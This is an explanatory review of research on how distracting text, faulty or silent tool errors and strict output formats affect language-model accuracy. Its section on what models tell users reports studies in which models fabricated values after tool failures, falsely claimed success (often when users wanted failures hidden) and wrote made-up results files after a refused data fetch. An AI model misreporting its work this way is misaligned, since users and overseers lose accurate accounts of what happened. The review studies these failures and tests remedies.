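The team also interrupted the same unfinished reasoning to ask Qwen3-32B how confident it was. The model chose the highest of ten categories in 41.2% of cases without the plays and 85.4% with them, which could explain why it stopped. But when the team asked for a number from 0 to 99, the share of top scores rose only from 82.1% to 90.2%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording of the question.

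### Does shorter reasoning cause the lost accuracy?

Reduced checking probably causes some of the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 Olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the plays as irrelevant text, and accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems, where extra checking should matter most.

Other results show that shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% less reasoning when GPQA questions came as a second turn, yet its accuracy fell by less than a point. The reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shrank by fairly similar amounts after Shakespeare (66%) and in a second turn (58%), but its accuracy fell by 20.7 points after Shakespeare and 5.8 in a second turn.

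A more direct test added the line "Wait, let's check everything again." to finished reasoning from the Shakespeare condition. The models then continued with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored when given the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to only 69.3% without them, far below the 74.5% it scored when given the problem alone. The gap between Qwen's two rechecks is about three problems in 400, so there is little evidence that the plays make this model's checking less effective.

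The strongest evidence against a simple link between reasoning length and accuracy comes from fine-tuning. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to reason at normal length on examples preceded by Shakespeare or unrelated conversation. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the prompt, training restored the length of the model's reasoning on MATH-500, from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, but raised its accuracy only from 89.1% to 89.8%. Without the conversation, the trained model scored 96.1%.

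### Attention heads and the word "Berlin"

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head assigns a weight to every position it can access, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those positions in these proportions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the token scores, or logits, that appear in the sampling formula.

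*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the phrase "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin". The table shows how placing a sentence or word before it changes the logit of "Berlin".

| Text in front | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
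| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer remark about computers lowers the logit almost as much as a false statement about the capital. This comparison can mislead because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 2 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Across a set of factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of sentence raised both the logit and the lead. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens did more harm, reducing the lead by 0.73 to 1.26 across the five models.

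To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head h a score:

s(h) = average of a × max(0, D₀ − D₁).

Here a is the share of the head's attention from the final position that goes to the irrelevant text. D₀ is what the head directly adds to the right answer's logit without that text, and D₁ is what it directly adds with the text present. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and adds less to the right answer's logit when that text is present. The team calls the highest scorers intrusion heads.

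In these heads, information from the irrelevant sentence raises the logits of words such as "Computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads contribute less from the question itself. The model still represents information about Germany, but that information contributes less to the answer. The loss of support is partly true by definition, because the score selects heads that show it. The extra support for words from the distractor is a separate finding, because the score does not select for it.

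### Blocking ten heads

If these heads do harm by reading irrelevant text, stopping them from reading it should help. A head's output is P + U, where P comes from the added text and U from everything else. Blocking the added text removes P. Since the weights must still add up to 1, it also enlarges the rest:

P + U becomes U / (1 − a).

A head that gave 20% of its attention to the added text now passes on everything else at 1.25 times the strength.

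Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total. They chose the heads on factual questions and left out those that the model also uses to read helpful text. They then tested four models on other tasks. Two used maths problems with distractors (GSM-IC and GSM-DC), and two used questions about Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) or medical abstracts (PubMedQA) with irrelevant passages added. The measure is the share of lost accuracy that the change restores,

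R = (E − D) / (C − D),

where C is the clean accuracy, D the accuracy with distractors and E the accuracy with distractors and the heads blocked. Mistral-7B, for example, solved 66% of the GSM-IC problems without distractors, 38% with them and 51% after the blocking, so R is 13 / 28, or 46%.

R averaged 57% across the four tasks. Blocking 20 heads, including some that attend to helpful text, restored only about 30%. The same heads ranked highest on nearly every task, which suggests they aren't specific to factual questions.

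The benefit was uneven. With eight irrelevant passages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18% to 47%, but with four it stayed at 44%. The paper gives two recovery figures for PubMedQA, 63.3% in the main results and 45.3% in an appendix, and using the lower one would reduce the overall average to 52%. The results tables omit the number of questions used for each figure. On held-out factual questions of the kind used to find the heads, blocking a related set of 20 heads reliably helped only three of the five models.

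The paper's larger figure, a recovery of 97.6%, comes from what the team calls an oracle replacement. The model runs a second time without the distractor, and at every step the experimenters copy the vector at the final position of this clean run into the distracted run. This can't serve as a remedy, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use the clean answer. It is also less informative about the cause than it looks, because the copying took place at layer 30 of 32 for three of the four models and at layer 26 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. By then the model has done most of its calculation, so copying the vector comes close to copying the answer.

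The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and the study of individual heads also used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. All are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The team tried only the oracle replacement on larger models, of 32 to 72 billion parameters. In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, blocking ten heads changed the right answer's logit by less than 0.02 on factual questions preceded by irrelevant text.

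It is therefore unknown whether similar heads make a model like Qwen3.5-27B stop checking. The two effects may be separate, though the evidence is slight. The drop in the logit stopped growing at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, while reasoning kept getting shorter as Rodionov and colleagues added thousands more.

Lee and colleagues also examined attention in the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On simple arithmetic problems with a misleading sentence, the model attended more to that sentence when it answered wrongly. This is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment, in which Kukreja and colleagues changed the attention and then measured the result, because a model that is already going wrong may attend to the distractor more often.

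### Prompts and filters

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant text, which raised Codex's accuracy by about five points in the 2023 tests by Shi and colleagues. Newer attempts have been less successful. Rodionov and colleagues used a prompt demanding maximum effort and thoroughness. When Shakespeare text came before the question, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 67.8% to 70.5% and Gemma's from 67.0% to 70.9%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0% to 61.8%. Changes of this size could be chance. Reasoning length doesn't explain them, because Qwen's reasoning got slightly shorter and gpt-oss-120b's got 14% longer.

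Removing the irrelevant text before the model starts would restore its normal accuracy, but it is hard to decide what to remove. Lee and colleagues tried three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt, keep notes or organise advice into a kind of handbook. None helped much on NoisyBench. They removed only some of the noise and sometimes threw out information the task needed. The model doing the cleaning also has to read the distractors, so they can mislead it too.

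Lee and colleagues advise putting the question at the end of the prompt, after any documents. This seems sensible, but their evidence for it is unclear. The largest loss occurred when random chat history came after the question, but they also report losses when documents came before it, which is where they recommend putting them. A larger model may help up to a point. In the Qwen3 family, resistance to distractors generally grew with size, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

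### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct, which combines questions and answers with distractors, hints or both. The hints help with the question without giving the answer. The team used the set for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and for reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

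An ordinary reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so a model can earn it by luck or from memory even if the distractor misled its reasoning. The team therefore added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model must copy or paraphrase the helpful information between two markers while it reasons, and it earns the extra reward if a judge model finds that the passage matches the known source.

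The table shows the harmonic mean of the 11 NoisyBench scores for three models, before and after each kind of training. One figure is corrected, as explained below.

| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Ordinary reward | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 (corrected) |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
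| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 with RARE, a gain of 55%, but the 11 scores in that row don't produce this number. Their reciprocals add up to 0.2464, so their harmonic mean is 11 / 0.2464 = 44.6, a gain of 25%. Their ordinary average is 51.0, so confusing the two averages doesn't explain the error.

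Most of RARE's remaining advantage in that row comes from one logic test, BBEH-Mini, where the score is 33.4 with RARE and 15.9 with the ordinary reward. Without that test, the averages are 46.2 and 44.4.

The starting point for Qwen3-4B is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking scores 45.2 with random documents, slightly more than the corrected result after training. According to the appendix, the team trained this same model, yet the training table lists a starting score of 35.7. On AIME25, the untrained model scores 60.0 in one table and 18.7 in the other. Different settings may explain these discrepancies, but they still make the improvement hard to interpret.

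The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model provides better evidence, because its scores before training agree between the two tables. With hard negatives, reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward raised its mean score from 26.8 to 39.7, and adding RARE raised it to 42.4. The model scored 48.5 without distractors, so training recovered most of the loss, and most of that recovery came from the ordinary reward.

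Because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the training set's hard negatives, the model may partly have learned to recognise Gemini's style. That can't explain the whole improvement, since the model's score on Musique, a retrieval task without Gemini-written distractors, rose from 8.1 to 30.3. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest of the three models, RARE added only one to three points over no training, and without an estimate of the noise it's unclear how much of that gain is real.

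Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor, including those with random chat history. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model could already do. But when Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.1% on clean prompts and from 91.4% to 93.8% on prompts that followed Shakespeare text. They reused a tenth of the model's original training examples and changed the model in much smaller steps. They tested it with the same kind of text they had trained it on, so its resistance to other distractors is unknown.

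### Does more reasoning help?

The studies seem to conflict on whether distractors lengthen or shorten reasoning. In NoisyBench, models reasoned for longer when a distractor was similar to the question (a hard negative), whereas in *Reasoning Shift* irrelevant text made reasoning shorter. A likely explanation is that a model can dismiss a Shakespeare play at once but needs more reasoning to tell whether a hard negative is relevant. The Olympiad lemmas fit this explanation too, since they were on the right subject but weren't written to resemble a particular problem. Confidence may follow the same pattern. Qwen3-32B reported higher confidence with Shakespeare in the prompt, while in NoisyBench the models' token probabilities became more spread out, a sign of uncertainty, as the number of hard negatives grew.

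Lee and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning improves answers by generating five answers to each question and sorting them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. Because the comparison is between answers to the same question, the results can't be explained by hard questions needing more reasoning. They still don't show that longer reasoning causes errors, since confusion could cause both.

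Experiments that change the amount of reasoning suggest the opposite, at least for text unrelated to the question. A little reasoning made GPT-5.4 more stable in Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-word test, and the forced recheck in *Reasoning Shift* raised accuracy, though only slightly while the plays stayed in the prompt.

Some reasoning is clearly better than none when the added text is unrelated, but further increases help little. None of these studies directly varied the amount of reasoning for hard negatives, the distractors that do the most damage, so they don't show whether a higher effort setting protects against them.

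## What does a model do with a wrong or misleading error message?

When a tool result includes an explicit error, models usually tell the user about the failure, although many choose the wrong next step. They do much worse when a tool returns wrong or empty data with no sign of an error. In one study, agents whose search tool kept returning the wrong pages scored lower than agents that got no information. Very few studies have tested error messages that are themselves false.

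### How a failure reaches the model

When a model calls a tool, the program that runs the tool adds the result to the conversation as text. As Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, this text is all the model receives when a tool fails. The text may be incomplete or wrong.

Suppose a user asks an airline's assistant to move a booking from 12 June to 14 June, and the model calls a tool that changes bookings. The table shows five things that could go wrong.

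| Fault | What the model receives | What happened | Right reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, clear error | "Service busy, no change made" | The booking system was overloaded | Send the same call again |
| True, vague error | "Request failed" | The call had the date in the wrong format | Look up the booking, compare the call with the tool's instructions and correct it |
| False error after a success | "Request timed out" | The booking moved to 14 June, but the confirmation got lost | Look up the booking and confirm the change without sending the call again |
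| Error naming the wrong cause | "Card declined" | The flight on 14 June is full | Check the card, then look for other causes and offer another flight |
| Silent failure | "Success" | The booking is still for 12 June | Look up the booking before confirming, then try again or report the failure |

Retrying isn't always the right response to a clear error message. If the message shows that the date format is wrong, the model should correct the call. If it includes a replacement for a retired tool, the model should use that tool. If it shows that the fare can't be changed, the model should stop and tell the user.

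The model sees only the second column. A timeout message reads the same whether or not the booking has moved, so a fair test can't expect the model to resend the call in one case and hold back in the other. It can expect a check. If a share p of timed-out changes actually went through, resending without a check duplicates the action in that share of cases, and looking first is worthwhile whenever

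p × (cost of a duplicate) > cost of one look-up.

Asking for a weather forecast twice costs almost nothing, but for a payment even a small p justifies the check.

False information can also come from the user. A user might paste a compiler message about an undefined variable on line 12, although the code defines that variable on line 10 and the real fault is a missing bracket. The message may have come from an older version of the file. A good assistant would compare the message with the code, point out that they don't match, and run the code if it can. The message contains a claim that the model can check, unlike a bare "Are you sure?"

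No published test seems to use wrong compiler messages. The nearest experiment, which Woo and colleagues cite, presented a false claim, in the same words each time, as the model's own thought, a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. In maths and logic tasks, models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it wasn't presented as their own thought. This is encouraging for claims a model can check by reasoning, but it may not carry over to messages from a compiler the model can't run.

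### Clear errors and where they appear

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way an error is presented to a model changes what the model does next. They used three kinds of error: a temporary fault, where the model should repeat the call; a fixable mistake, where it should call again with the value named in the message; and a refusal, where it should stop and tell the user. Their first study tested six open models on 60 invented scenarios for each kind of error. The error appeared either in the tool result or in a note from the software running the tools, with or without a sentence of guidance such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

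When the error was in the tool result, as usual, and the models had no guidance, five of the six repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. They corrected fixable calls in 2% to 80% of cases. When the error was in the note instead, the same five almost always acted correctly, even without guidance. They could evidently interpret the message but often failed to act on it in a tool result.

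The note replaced the failed call in the conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after a refusal. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool again." When the failed call stayed in the conversation and the message followed in a new user turn, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

A second study tested 13 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, placing the same note either in place of the failed call or after it. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a refusal in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result, 2% when the note replaced the failed call and 100% when the note followed it. Across all models, keeping the failed call rather than replacing it raised the share of correct actions by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger one, but without the two Llama models the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points.

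The team also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions and tested one model from each group. A note after the failed call raised correct actions by 34.4 points for both models, to 55.6% and 57.8%. This comparison adds guidance and changes the position, so it doesn't show the effect of position alone. The result is also modest, since the models had instructions on what to do and still did something else more than 40% of the time.

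All these runs used greedy decoding on software that produces identical text every time, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. The differences might be larger or smaller at a normal temperature.

To use such notes in practice, software has to recognise the kind of error. Woo and colleagues wrote rules for this and tested them on ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures. The notes raised success on open errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for large ones, and made no detectable difference on tasks without a fault. The rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program that was told which fault the testers had planted did another 17 to 19 points better. On a second benchmark, which scores the final state of longer tasks, the notes had no measurable effect.

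Advice to retry is risky when a call changes something. Woo and colleagues warn that a payment or an update may have succeeded despite a timeout, as with the false error in the booking example. Their two controlled studies used only tools that read data, so they couldn't measure duplicate actions.

### Vague and rewritten errors

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, include errors that a program has rewritten to make them ambiguous or misleading. The benchmark has 6,800 tasks in which an agent must edit records, retrieve information, manage files or schedule events. Besides rewritten errors, it plants timeouts, rate limits, permission failures and changes to the parameters a tool expects. The faults occur at exactly the same points on every run, and each task limits the number of steps, calls and retries. Since an agent could otherwise succeed by trying endlessly, the main measure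 is the share of tasks it completes with no more than k tool calls:

S(k) = (1/N) × (number of tasks completed with at most k calls).

The published results provide little evidence about language models, because the three agents tested are programs with fixed rules. All three completed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks, whether they were allowed 4 tool calls or 32. One uses a simple strategy, and the other two also repair calls that don't match the tool's requirements. Repairing calls let those two recover from half of the timeouts and half of the changed parameters, but hardly changed how many of the tasks with these problems they completed.

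None of the three completed a task with a rate limit or a permission failure. Success depends on the final state and the number of successful calls, so an agent that correctly stopped and reported a refusal would apparently get no credit either. The rewritten errors have no separate result. If the other four groups are equal in size, their success rates average 25%, the same as the overall score. In that case, either the success rate on the rewritten errors was also about 25%, or they aren't a separate group in the test set.

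### When the tool is wrong and gives no error

The oldest line of work is on silent failures. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues objected to the common assumption that tool errors come with a signal, and used a faulty calculator and other tools to test whether models notice wrong results without one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a later study of the same problem, reports that the models in the earlier study often accepted the calculator's wrong answers, and that a short warning in the prompt helped them detect more of these.

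In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a broken tool can be worse than having no tool information at all. Their agents had up to eight steps to search a small set of Wikipedia pages and answer. The prompt, available actions and decoding stayed the same, and only the text returned by the tool changed. The tool returned either the correct evidence, nothing useful, or paragraphs from pages other than the one requested, called "shuffled feedback".

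The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, and FEVER, which requires judging whether evidence supports a claim. In a smaller test, the agent solved GSM8K maths problems with a calculator whose results were off by about 10%. HotpotQA scores are F1, and the other two are accuracy.

| Task and model | Correct results | No information | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
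| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

These scores show how often a tool could fail before an agent would be better off without it. Let g be the gain from correct results over no information, and l the loss from wrong results. If the tool is wrong throughout a share p of sessions and correct in the others, its average benefit is (1 − p)g − pl, which reaches zero at

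p = g / (g + l).

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, that is 22.5 / (22.5 + 17.6), or 56%. For GPT-4o it is 13.1 / (13.1 + 49.9), or 21%. GPT-4o, the stronger model, could already answer more questions, so a good tool helped it less and a bad one hurt it more.

A tool that is wrong for a whole session is an extreme case. When only the first search went wrong and later ones worked, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3 when it had no information. Wrong pages on a related subject still lowered the score to 9.5. A better search tool raised the score with correct results to 54.9 but left the score with shuffled results at 4.8.

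Trusting the wrong text may not be the main reason for the collapse. With shuffled results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so in many runs it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps instead of giving up on the tool and answering from memory. The FEVER scores also suggest a cause other than trust. Guessing among the three labels (supported, refuted or not enough evidence) should get about a third right, but Llama-3.1-8B got 3.1%. Its agents may often have given no label, or replied that they lacked evidence, which is a reasonable answer after reading only unrelated paragraphs. The calculator is a better test of misplaced trust because each wrong number looks like a proper result.

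Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. A warning that tool results might be unreliable raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other sent every query twice and rejected the result if the two replies shared too few words. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. With Qwen, the check never accepted a corrupted result, so better detection wouldn't have helped. After rejecting the bad text, the agent had only its own knowledge, which was often insufficient. Sending a query twice also catches errors only if they vary, and the faulty calculator repeated the same wrong number for the same sum.

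A correct tool also gives a wrong result if the call contains a mistake. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one detail of an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it. In a weather request, for example, changing London to Manchester made the tool return correct information about the wrong city. In 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

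Most of this effect disappeared when language models graded the answers. The combined vote of three judge models showed an increase of only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The judges compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the temperature, so they couldn't detect a wrong temperature. Gurram's main results came from a program that recomputed what the tool should have returned.

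Older results suggest that larger models cope better with mistakes that cause an error message. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, planted a faulty call in the agent's history and measured how often it still completed the task. When the call had an empty parameter, which a tool would normally reject, the completion rate fell by 5.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-72B. When the parameter had a wrong but valid value, their rates fell by 13.6 and 13.0 points, while GPT-4o's fell by only 2.4.

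### What the model tells the user

A model that can't finish a task can still report that honestly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,024 requests for a value that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance or a flight's status. The names and numbers were fictional, so the model couldn't know the answers, and every tool call returned the same unusable result.

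The main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool's description allowed for. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified them. In the study, a reply counts as dishonest if it presents a value that the tool's result can't support or refuses for a made-up reason, such as a privacy policy. The table shows the percentage of dishonest replies among the 86 requests with each fault. The neutral prompt omits the business prompt's instruction to base the answer on what the tool returns.

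| What the tool returned | Business prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Success", with [REDACTED] for the value | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| "Success", with garbled text for the value | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| "Success", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| "Success", without the right field | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5 | 8.1 |
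| Server error | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Timeout error | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost always honest about open errors. With the business prompt, the overall rate of dishonest responses was 14.1%, but this depends on the mix of faults, and six of the eight types were silent. For silent failures alone, the rate was 18.8%.

"Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these replies. The study uses it for both an invented balance of $4,182.30 and a reply that gives the balance as "#Zx!!", and the results don't separate the two. The rates are highest when a placeholder or garbled text appears in place of the value, which suggests that the model often just copied it. Copying that text is a poor answer, but few users would mistake it for their balance.

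Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the business prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 replies, 92 changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. When the instruction told the model to check the result but gave it no named way to report failure, the rate fell only to 6.5%. Adding the status line to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) also lowered the rate, but only to between 3.6% and 6.1%.

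The improvement was measured mostly on faults that the instruction names: errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. Sethi and colleagues confirmed the result on subjects they hadn't used to choose the instruction, but with the same kinds of fault. More importantly, no tool in the benchmark ever works, so the study can't show whether the instruction makes models reject good data.

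*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that models are honest about open errors. All 100 of its tasks showed the model a clear failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, yet 22.8% of replies from six models claimed a success that hadn't happened. Among the recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 34.0% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%.

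The difference lies in what the user asked for. A fifth of the tasks were neutral. In the others, the user expected a certain answer, was in a hurry, allowed only a fixed choice of answers or wanted the failure hidden. For the first three models tested, false claims of success reached 85.0% in the fixed-choice tasks and were also common when the user wanted the failure hidden. They were close to zero in the neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. The tasks differed along with the requests, so these figures don't prove that the wording caused the false claims. But they are consistent with Sethi and colleagues' view that models report an open failure when nobody pushes them to do otherwise.

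A plain instruction to be open about failures cut false success to 9.3%. A fixed reply form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. Like the OK or FAILED line, the form gives the model an explicit place to record a failure. Zhu and colleagues note that their tests, too, included no tasks in which the tool worked. The form changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

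Pressure can come from the task as well as the user. Woo and colleagues had a coding agent fetch data, write it to a file and check the file with tests, but the data service refused access. Without their note, Qwen3-8B reported the refusal in four of six runs and wrote a results file in two. Qwen3-32B did each in three of six. The contents of those files must have been made up. With the note, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no files. Twelve runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a model can make up data even when the error is explicit.

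### Are planted faults fair and realistic?

An agent counts as ignoring evidence only if it has seen that evidence first. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this condition in 1,191 runs of simulated shop and airline tasks with planted faults. In one fault, the airline's tool confirms a change but leaves the booking as it was, like the silent failure in the table of booking faults. An agent may read the unchanged booking and still confirm the change to the user, or it may confirm the change before reading the booking or without ever reading it. A simple count of false confirmations does not distinguish between these cases.

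The benchmark records the step T_E at which contrary evidence has fully appeared in the conversation and the step T_S at which the agent first uses the fact in question. The agent had the evidence in time only if T_E < T_S. Among the 44 runs in which an agent relied on the false information and the contrary evidence appeared at some point, the evidence came before the first use in 17 and after it in 27, so in most of these runs the agent wasn't ignoring available evidence when it first used the fact.

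The agents may still have made a mistake, because He and colleagues included only faults that an agent could have discovered beforehand with its tools. But a rule to read back every change would help only when an agent failed to look for the fault, not when it failed to believe the evidence.

*SSCBench* doesn't test whether its faults resemble real ones. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides better evidence on this because it copied faults from real production incidents. Its detector, which checks tool results against expected properties, caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, but only 6 of 27 that put wrong information in plausible text. The garbled values in Sethi and colleagues' test are therefore probably easier to notice than many real errors. *RITE* (2026), a test for online shopping agents, uses subtler faults, such as a nearly identical product, a shifted number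 or outdated information.

The detector also seemed less helpful on realistic faults. When it fires, it adds a note to the result that names the broken property and the tools that could help. According to Woo and colleagues, this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. On the faults copied from incidents, the detector didn't change how many tasks agents completed. The agents already completed about two-thirds of those tasks despite the faults, but completing a task didn't always mean avoiding the error. In about a fifth of the runs that the study could trace, the wrong value spread to later steps, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed.

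Nobody knows how common silent failures are in ordinary use. The detector flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. It flagged a higher share, 1.39%, in artificial tasks with no planted fault, so the 0.80% can't be used to estimate the real rate. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, adds that the fault may lie in the software between the agent and the tool. The model receives the same text wherever the fault lies, but repairing the tool wouldn't fix a fault in that software.

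### Does training with faulty tools help?

Training on tool failures can improve recovery. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes PALADIN, a method that trained agents on examples of failed calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Those failures were execution errors, but ToolMaze found that agents recover least well from silent failures.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning while a language model altered some tool results to include errors, gaps, false information or unnecessary detail. The language model also made some simulated users vague, inconsistent or wordy. Training began without this noise. Whenever the agent's success rate with one type of noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without it, that type became more severe and appeared in more of the practice runs, up to half of them.

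The team tested the agents on AgentNoiseBench, a 2026 benchmark that adds similar user and tool problems to simulated service tasks in six areas, including shops, airlines and food delivery. The table gives Qwen3-32B's average success rate across the six areas, weighted equally. Ordinary training here means GSPO, the reinforcement learning method that the noisy version builds on.

| Training | Without noise | With noise | Difference |
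|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary | 35.9 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 5.6 |

Ordinary training raised both scores but slightly widened the gap between them. Training with noise gave the highest score in every area, on tasks with and without noise. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. In the shop tasks with noise, it made 11.4 tool calls per task after training with noise, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training.

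The improvement is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not extend to unfamiliar faults, because several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench and its categories of noise resemble those used in training. The scores also combine user noise with tool noise, so they don't show how much better the agents became at handling errors. The method as described replaces a tool's result after the tool has run, so some agents may have seen an error for a change that had gone through, and there is no separate score for those cases.

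Adding more noise to training doesn't always improve results. On the food delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 11.75% of runs without any training, 16.00% after training without noise and 21.50% after training with the full method. When every practice run contained noise, its success rate was only 13.25%.

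## Does demanding a strict output format make answers worse?

A strict format can make answers worse, mainly when it keeps the model from working through the problem before it answers. Small open models tend to lose a few points of accuracy on hard questions when a prompt asks for a format such as JSON. Most recent commercial models lose little or no accuracy if the format is simple, but complex formats have caused large losses in some of them.

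A program that reads a model's output needs both the right content and the right form, and a model can supply one without the other. Suppose a program asks how long Jay needs to collect his 60 snowballs and expects a whole number of hours. The program will reject the reply "five hours", which is correct but in the wrong form. The reply "3" is more dangerous, because it is wrong but the program will accept it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore measures separately whether output fits the required structure and whether its values are correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which is about small models, describes the case to worry about as "wrong answer, valid schema".

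### How software enforces a format

JSON stores data in named fields, as in `{"answer": 5}`. A schema lists the fields that the output must contain and the type of value each may hold, such as text or a whole number. A prompt can simply ask the model to follow a schema. Constrained decoding forces it to. Before each token, software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest:

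new P(i) = P(i) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the allowed tokens had before.

Suppose the schema has a single field for a whole number, and the model has already generated `{"answer":`. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Next token | What follows | Probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing, and the answer is right | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | Nothing, and the answer is wrong | 20% | 40% |
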